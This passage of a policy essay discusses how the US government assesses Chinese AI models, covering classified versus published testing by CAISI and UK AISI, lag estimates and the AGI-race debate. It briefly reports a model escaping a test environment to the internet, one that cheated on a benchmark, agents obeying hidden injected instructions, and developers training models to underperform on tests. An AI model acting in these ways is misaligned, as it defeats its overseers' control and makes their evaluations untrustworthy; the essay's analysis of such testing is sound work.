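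If Zegart is right, her account supports the premise about technical skill, because the people who understood AI were the ones who were not surprised. But it counts against the premise that decisive evidence is secret, which seems to me the easiest one to dispute. The Cipher Brief article lists several public signs: detailed profiles of DeepSeek in the Chinese press from 2023, several pieces by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, and up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in subsidised computing from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Zegart's research assistant later found public information on 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had trained only in China.

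DeepSeek is an easy case, however, because it published its papers and its models' weights. Stanford's faculty would have much less to study if a military laboratory published nothing. R1 is therefore good evidence that Washington neglected public sources, but it doesn't show how much those sources can reveal about more secretive programmes.

The Cipher Brief article recommends collecting more intelligence on foreign technology and strengthening the technology office under the Director of National Intelligence, with the power to produce all-source analysis. It also recommends security clearances for more of the Commerce Department staff who run export controls, so that they can tell the agencies what they need to know. But it recommends that regular exchanges with the private sector be "mostly unclassified", and criticises the onerous procedures intelligence officers must follow before they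 may contact an American company. Relaxing those procedures would be much cheaper than building new secure facilities, and might have been enough in 2024.

### Jacob Stokes's proposal and William Hartung's objection

The decisions considered so far can be reversed if the intelligence turns out to be wrong, but a decision to step in and halt a Chinese AGI project cannot. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama who now works at CNAS, raises that possibility in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Without predicting when AGI will arrive, he supposes that it is imminent or already exists and asks how that would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. His recommendations include better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and a government exercise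 on when and how it might intervene to halt a Chinese project.

Press coverage made this sound more like a call for war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, drawing on a story in the South China Morning Post, mocks it as a plan to "simply bomb their data centers". Stokes discusses bombing, including strikes before China has developed AGI, but he calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, as *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French article on the report, notes. An exercise of this kind would not be very new. RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, already runs crisis exercises about AGI in which somebody plays the national security adviser, according to Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*.

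A week after the report came out, Stokes said at an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. This may be the strongest version of the premise that important decisions depend on a foreign programme. A president deciding whether to bomb a Chinese data centre would need better evidence than benchmark scores and job advertisements.

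William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, replied that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He added that attacking data centres because of how China might or might not use them later would be "the height of recklessness". Better intelligence could partly answer his second objection, for example by revealing an actual plan to attack the United States. It would not reduce the risk of nuclear war, because China could retaliate just as hard even if the assessment behind the strikes were correct.

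Better intelligence could make such measures more or less likely, depending largely on what it showed. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but it led the US military to prepare to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026), which cites CNN. Competent reviewers who could check such claims against other sources would make such mistakes less likely. Similarly, cleared model evaluators might recognise that an alarming report about a Chinese model was based on one lucky run.

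Good intelligence could also remove a reason not to attack a foreign AI project. A president who does not know which data centre matters, or how close a project is to success, has little basis for ordering a strike. Knowing both would make a strike more practical, and sabotage by hacking even more so. Wilkins quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", so a government might demand less certainty before trying one.

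The evidence needed to justify a strike may also be unobtainable. Stokes acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable", so an agency might have no particular moment to detect. Even a successful strike might not stop the programme, because the weights of the trillion-parameter model described earlier would fit on a single storage drive. The agency would need to know about every copy as well as every building, and public talk of bombing gives China a reason to spread those copies around. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), presented Stokes's report as turning a hypothetical technology into an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure.

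A competent classified capacity would probably prevent some attacks based on false alarms and make an attack more likely when the alarm was true. People who support it as a way to restrain the use of force therefore have to assume that most alarms would be false, or that a president who received a true one would still choose to negotiate.

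## The case for open testing and the case that the need is overstated

Some critics of a classified capacity want the US government to test Chinese models in the open and publish the results. Others doubt that China is secretly racing to build superhuman AI, so they see no such race for cleared evaluators to uncover. A critic can hold one view without the other. Daniel Remler, who makes the fullest case for open testing, is concerned about China and wants the United States to damage Chinese AI developers as well as test their models.

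### Daniel Remler's case for publishing

In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security in August 2026, Remler argues that CAISI, a civilian body, should regularly evaluate Chinese models and publish its findings. He led AI diplomacy at the State Department and has written about Chinese models for CNAS.

Businesses need published test results because many already use Chinese models and few sellers have checked them. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. According to Remler, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Its documentation now warns customers that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A company that wants to know whether a Chinese model writes insecure code has to test the model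 itself or trust somebody who has, and a classified report would not help.

Open findings are also easier to share with allies. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from UK AISI. Remler wants close partners in an existing network of ten governments to make joint assessments routine, and would also include testing bodies from countries outside the network, such as India, Poland and Taiwan. Washington could show classified findings to Britain, but it would probably show much less to some of these governments and nothing to most of their companies.

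Outsiders can also find things that official testers miss. In August 2026 a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. It helped that Moonshot had made the model available, not that the two institutes had published their assessment. But researchers can dispute the score in a published assessment and, if it describes the method, repeat the test.

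Remler's last reason is that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and friendly governments. He thinks evidence would also help a restriction survive in court. He offers two precedents, and the first supports him better than the second. In January 2025 the Commerce Department defined a category of technology for internet-connected cars and prohibited it when it came from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Test results could help define a similar category of AI models. But when the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it relied on Russia's legal power to compel the company to help the intelligence services, not on how well the software performed. A ban on Moonshot modelled on that one would depend on the company's ties to Chinese security services, and the best evidence of those might well be secret.

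The same is true of his plan to weaken Chinese developers through export controls. Remler cites a statement by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Open testing would give Remler evidence about the finished model, but he would need other sources to learn how Moonshot built it, including where it used the chips.

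Remler's experience also suggests that putting a civilian body in charge is not enough. He recalls that government testers examined R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. He doesn't attribute the delay to secrecy rules. He now wants a clear directive from the commerce secretary and about $60 million a year for CAISI, at least four times its current budget. The money would pay for more tests, but a later secretary could withdraw the directive, and the White House could overrule it.

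### The publication halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. The next day, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an intensifying debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

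The Journal, citing unnamed sources, linked the pause to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House said publicly only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda.

Concern about Mythos might justify withholding information about an unreleased American model's capabilities, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it about a Chinese model that anyone can download. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Supporters of open testing could accept a classified process alongside CAISI's public one, but the timing of the pause gave them reason to worry that the classified process would replace it.

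On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped to give the instruction to stop publication. In the letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked for CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask it to declassify anything. He argued that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings helped the private groups that build new tests. But his wording let the officials who had reportedly stopped publication decide what was possible.

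Whatever the instruction said, it did not end publication about Chinese models, since the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out later. Remler counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026.

But the reports may have become narrower. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in his letter of 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to study whether such models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna treated this as an instruction that the Commerce Department was failing to follow, though "as appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. He asked for an explanation by 1 September and asked whether CAISI would test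 future Chinese models for propaganda.

Khanna was relying on press reports. The omission could be innocent, since the Kimi K3 assessment was a preliminary report on hacking and the testers had only a week. If someone did suppress findings on propaganda, it was probably not for security reasons, because a hacker gains nothing from learning that a model denies the Tiananmen Square massacre.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. This claim is too broad if it includes the summer's work on Chinese models. The record is consistent with a pause that mainly covers American models, with exceptions for Chinese ones, but no published instruction confirms this.

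Outsiders have also struggled to get documents about the voluntary testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

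### What publication can give away

There are sensible reasons not to publish everything. Criminals can use a high score on a hacking test to choose a model. A description of the prompts and software that produced the score is worse, because it saves them the work of figuring out how to get that performance from the model.

The benefit of secrecy depends on who controls the model. Criminals can run their own tests on an open-weight model, so withholding official results might delay them by only a few weeks. If CAISI finds a way round the safeguards on an American company's model, someone could use it the same day CAISI publishes it. CAISI could instead tell the company, wait for a fix and then publish, as security researchers often do with ordinary software flaws.

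Foreign developers would read the reports too. If a report found that Moonshot's safeguards were weak, the company might strengthen them, which would be good for almost everyone. But a developer that knew which questions CAISI used to detect propaganda could train its model to answer those questions blandly and change nothing else. If a high hacking score led to restrictions, a developer could also train its model to do badly on the test.

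The argument that publication reveals what a government knows applies mainly to unreleased models, where a result could expose an intelligence source. Beijing can run a released model such as Kimi K3 itself, so an American score for it would not expose one. Not publishing can also reveal information. If CAISI reported on every major Chinese release within a week and then skipped one, Chinese officials would wonder why. A fixed rule about what to publish and when would make such gaps rarer.

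These are good reasons to withhold test questions and methods, and sometimes to delay a report, but they do not seem to justify stopping reports on Chinese open-weight models altogether. The case for open testing also has little bearing on models that no outsider can obtain. Even if Remler is right about everything a company needs to know before it uses Kimi K3, the government might still need cleared evaluators to assess a secret military model, provided there is some reason to think one might exist.

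### Whether China is racing to superhuman AI

Much of the alarm about hidden Chinese programmes comes from a belief that China is racing towards AGI or systems that exceed people at everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke dispute this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025). They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made it a national target. They saw no sign of heavy spending on a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government was instead pushing the rest of the economy to adopt AI through its AI+ programme. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the fear of China to oppose regulation.

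Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee much the same in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers want cheaper models, wider use of them, and AI built into robots, cars and factories. Chan also notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much in a year as Alibaba. Chan does see something like a Manhattan Project in China, but its purpose is to free the country from foreign chips.

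China's official plans also put little emphasis on AGI. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so a hasty translation could make an ordinary industrial policy look like a race to build AGI.

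Published plans are fairly weak evidence about a secret project, since a government would leave the project out of them. Money and chips are better evidence, because even a secret project would need both. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. That could change if China produces more chips, because the government would have more to set aside for a secret programme. Chan reports that Chinese chipmakers want to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two.

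In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and found very little evidence for that claim. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as calling OpenAI a model when it is a company, and defining AGI as both equal to people and better than all of them.

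The commission recommended an enormous programme without publishing any evidence that China was racing. Its report was careless but could still be right about the race, which Lovely did not claim to have disproved. Helberg has since become a senior official at the State Department.

Critics of the race story worry that believing it could make it true. Lovely compares the story with the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American politicians greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. Suppose a US agency reports, with low confidence, that China may have a hidden AGI project, and the president responds by doubling American spending on AI. Chinese leaders, who had thought of AI mainly as a way to raise productivity, see the Americans treating it as a decisive weapon and start their own project. A more modest version may already have happened. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant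 at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that Washington's talk of a race for "global dominance" had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

These critics were mostly attacking public claims. Secret estimates could do more harm, because officials can cite them without showing anyone the evidence. But people with access to secrets can also debunk a bad claim. According to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official eventually concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

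### Reasons to look anyway

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a June 2025 paper, that his evidence had a serious gap because he could not see into China's defence sector. Adoption targets and Alibaba's budget show what the civilian economy is doing, but a military laboratory might have quite different aims.

In January 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published a full-page article about AGI by two scholars at China's National Defence University. They argued that AGI would do much more than improve existing weapons, urged readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with it, and doubted that people could control it. The article is evidence that at least some people in the Chinese state, including military officers, take AGI seriously, though it does not show that the army has a laboratory working on it.

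In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay was signed Qing Yuan. A blog post, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, some Chinese readers took the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The essay does not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view more than the leadership's.

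The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials regard superhuman AI as an American fantasy, but it is much weaker evidence that they are trying to build it. Leaders who feared losing control of such a system would have a reason to hold back, or possibly to build it first and on their own terms. Other signals from Beijing are mixed. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the dangers in those warnings.

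Asking China directly would be cheaper than spying, but the answers would probably come slowly. In a follow-up, *Qiushi* proposed that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would let a foreign government see an unreleased Chinese model.

Doubt about whether a hidden programme exists can itself be a reason to look for one. A lack of public evidence is much less reassuring when the programme might be military than when it would be civilian. In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts with a 10% belief that China has a secret AGI project. If a civilian project would leave a public trace 60% of the time, finding none should lower the estimate to about 4%. If the project were military and would leave a trace only 20% of the time, finding none should lower the estimate only to about 8%.

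Suppose an intelligence agency searches for the military project. It would detect a real one 70% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when none existed. If it reports nothing, the estimate falls to about 3%, which might calm a government that was thinking of racing. If it reports a project, the estimate rises only to just under 40%. The report would still be more likely false than true, and a president who treated it as proof could start the race that Lovely fears.

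Model evaluators with security clearance could help most by reducing false alarms. If their review cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% without missing more real projects, about three in four alarms would be correct. But they could do harm if they were too eager to find a threat. The fear of a race therefore gives governments some reason to have such evaluators, but also to worry about who they are and who can challenge them.

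A rival can also be dangerous without racing to AGI. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, partly because people there expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years. If he is right, Washington has less reason to look for a secret Chinese leap and more reason to find out how quickly China can copy American advances. A military laboratory that retrained an ordinary open-weight model for hacking would not be racing to AGI, but American hospitals would still need to know how well the model could hack.

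### Michael Kuiken's advice to assume surprise

Michael Kuiken, who proposed an AGI Manhattan Project to his fellow members of the US-China commission, concluded instead from the uncertainty that the United States should act decisively without waiting for a warning. He told Axios in February 2025, shortly after R1's release, that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and that "we shouldn't rely on the intelligence community to tell us suddenly" that China was further ahead than they had thought.

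Kuiken has a point about warning. An agency would report nothing whether it had missed a hidden project or correctly found that none existed. A government that prepared only after an alarm would therefore be unprepared for any project the agency missed. This is the best argument for spending money on preparation rather than on better forecasts.

Whether the advice is sensible depends on which preparations the government makes. Fixing flaws in power stations, keeping spare equipment and rehearsing the response to a cyberattack would be useful whether the attacker was China, a criminal gang or an American model that had escaped its test environment. A government can do these things without knowing the capability lag and without threatening anyone.

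Kuiken instead wanted the US government to sign contracts with AI companies to reach AGI first, as it had contracted with industry to build the atomic bomb and put a man on the moon. That is a much riskier response to ignorance. The project could give China a reason to start racing if it is not already doing so. If it is, an American project might keep the lead, but both countries would have less time to make their systems safe. Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks, but said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government.

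It is also hard to see what would persuade someone to stop assuming surprise. Reassuring intelligence would not count for much, because they already assume the agencies might have missed something. This matters less for inexpensive precautions, which a government can keep up for decades. But an AGI race, or emergency measures that interrupt hospitals and power supplies, would eventually require somebody to judge whether the threat was real enough to justify them.

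## What tests of released Chinese models show

A government can start by testing the models a Chinese laboratory has released. By December 2026 CAISI had reported on Chinese models six times, once jointly with UK AISI, which had also published two assessments of its own. An outsider can learn from these reports, without secret intelligence, roughly how capable the released models are and how easily people could misuse them.

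### The evaluations so far

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The gap depended heavily on the subject. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 89.0% on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 73.5%.

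The same table covers Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its Cybench score was also 40.0%, but it beat GPT-5 on one set of competition maths problems by 93.1% to 91.8%. Developers in both countries have since released much stronger models, so these results are mostly out of date.

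| Chinese model | Who tested it, and when they published | Compared with | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine benchmarks: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, maths | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Nine benchmarks: hacking, software, science, maths | Similar to a US model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 at hacking |
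| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Earlier US models, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 70 short hacking tasks; simulated networks | Four to seven months behind at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | The best US models at hacking | 41 browser flaws; one simulated network | 32% on the browser flaws; 17 of 32 steps on the network, against 28.5 for the US models |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | Other open-weight models | Hacking | The best open-weight model at hacking so far |
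| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, 8 December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Three new simulated networks | Comparable |

Results for the two Kimi models show how quickly such findings go out of date. In July, according to NIST, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. That network has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms.

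Less than five months later, UK AISI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new simulated networks with stronger security. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. At that price, a criminal group could afford many failed attempts.

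Several other organisations tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released between the two Kimi models. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 realistic attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

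### How scores become a lag in months

CAISI combines the results of many benchmarks with a method adapted from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It weighted five subjects equally, so a subject with three benchmarks did not count more than a subject with one.

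CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 200-point gap therefore changes the odds by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. A model 200 points weaker has odds of about 0.32, so it solves the task about 24% of the time (0.32 / 1.32).

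The same 200-point gap makes less difference on an easy task. If the stronger model succeeds 99% of the time, the weaker one still succeeds about 97% of the time. A benchmark that is easy for both models can therefore make them look almost equal.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, an American model from the same month, 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 should solve it about 7% of the time. Benchmark averages usually show a smaller difference because they mix these tasks with ones that both models solve or both fail. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking challenges, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%.

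CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting ability against release date. It fits one straight line to the American models that set a new national record and another to the Chinese ones. V4 is at 800 points on the chart. The nearest American match at that level is GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months before V4, and that interval is the lag.

If American models rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in eight months, they gained about 58 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress at that rate. The trend line is also uncertain, because CAISI has to fit it to a few record-setting models and progress is not perfectly steady. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, so much of the rise to 1,260 seems to have come in the last few months.

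A lag in months also describes the past. V4 was about eight months behind because American models had first reached its level about eight months earlier, and that would have been true even if OpenAI had never released GPT-5.5. A power company that wants to know how long it has before a Chinese model matches GPT-5.5 needs a forecast, because Chinese developers might take more or less time to match it than they took to match earlier models.

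### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on who chooses the tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found a lag of eight months on a set of benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested only hacking and found that V4 was about five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

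Some of the benchmark results DeepSeek reported were right, although it had an obvious reason to report flattering ones. On three sets of maths problems, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 scored between 96% and 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. The private questions may explain part of this gap, but PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

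Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models from different years should not all be judged by one fixed set. Once the best models approach 100%, weaker models keep improving and the gap appears to close, even if the best models are pulling away on harder work. CAISI reduces this problem by mixing old and new benchmarks on one scale, but it still has to keep adding difficult ones.

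Test results also depend on elicitation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not try techniques tailored to each one. A foreign military that planned to use a model would have strong reason to try such techniques.

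The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in its own assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month. A difference almost three times the standard error is unlikely to be chance, so something about the test had probably changed. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the best American models score 76.2% on average, so the discrepancy matters little when comparing GLM-5.2 with them. It would matter more when comparing two Chinese models a few points apart.

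Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern flaws in the same piece of browser software. A model could do badly on them and still be good at stealing passwords or moving through a company's network. Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so a reader who looked only at hacking would have underrated it.

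The sample was also small. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, but if they were a random sample of similar flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and an attacker with 100 such flaws to try might succeed with several. One success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. More attempts would narrow that range, but the two institutes had only a week.

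In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese model release. CAISI took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, including nine days after it had finished the work. Three days would be enough to warn businesses that a model has weak safeguards, but probably not to estimate reliably how far it lags behind the frontier. CAISI might therefore have to publish a quick warning first and the full scores later.

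The measured gap also depends on the choice of American models. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the restricted Mythos Preview and with public models such as GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was about 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and about 36 behind Mythos Preview. The comparison with GPT-5.5 better reflects what an ordinary American company can buy, while the one with Mythos Preview is a better guide to the country's lead. The true lead could be larger still, because American developers keep some models to themselves, though Chinese developers may do the same.

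### Independent estimates of the lag

Outside researchers have made similar estimates. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies a lag of about four months at hacking, and its comparison with GPT-5.2 implies about six months overall. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

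Some of the disagreement may come from the date used to measure the lag. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Epoch's estimate as a match with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Read literally, that means late March to late April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and measuring from that release would make the lag only four or five months.

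The shortest recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind. Estimates for open-weight models are not always estimates for China, because they can include American models such as Ergo and they leave out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private.

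A joint report in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on competition with China drew a stronger conclusion. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example was an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. They are probably right that six months is too optimistic an estimate of the lag in hacking, but the lag has not collapsed. UK AISI concluded in December that it had broadly held, although the available models could do more damage than before.

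This supports Remler's argument in *Red Lines* that governments should measure what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far behind they are. The existence of a better American model does not make a hospital safer from a Chinese one. The lag still helps in estimating how long defenders have to prepare. Public estimates of the lag for released models range from about three to eight months, so the twelve-month lag in the earlier patching example looks unlikely. A government that needs 90 days to make repairs would still want to know whether the lag is closer to three months or eight.

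### The framing of the DeepSeek report

NIST announced the September 2025 report under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and said that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called DeepSeek's models "like Huawei on steroids".

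The most quoted figure was that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using American models to follow malicious instructions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as reading somebody's email. In this kind of test, the testers hide an instruction in the material the agent reads, as an attacker would, and see whether the agent obeys it. The result is a good reason not to give such an agent access to a company's email, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek built the weakness on purpose or that Beijing was using it.

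The claim about cost depended on which models CAISI compared. It found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. In CAISI's 2026 test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It is odder to call low adoption a shortcoming, because a model that few people use might still be excellent, and Washington would prefer a dangerous Chinese model to have few users.

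A defender of CAISI could reasonably reply that the government had asked it to look for risks in foreign models, and that it published the scores, so readers did not have to accept the headline. The 2026 reports are also more balanced. CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed" and said the model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

However, old figures are still cited after the models they describe have been superseded. In June 2026, Remler repeated the 12-times figure in *Red Lines* and applied it to DeepSeek-based agents in general, though the result was about nine months old. A few weeks later, CAISI reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it had tried worked on GLM-5.2. That model comes from a different company, so the result shows that a weakness in one Chinese model may be absent from another, but not that DeepSeek has fixed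 the problem.

### Safeguards and security flaws

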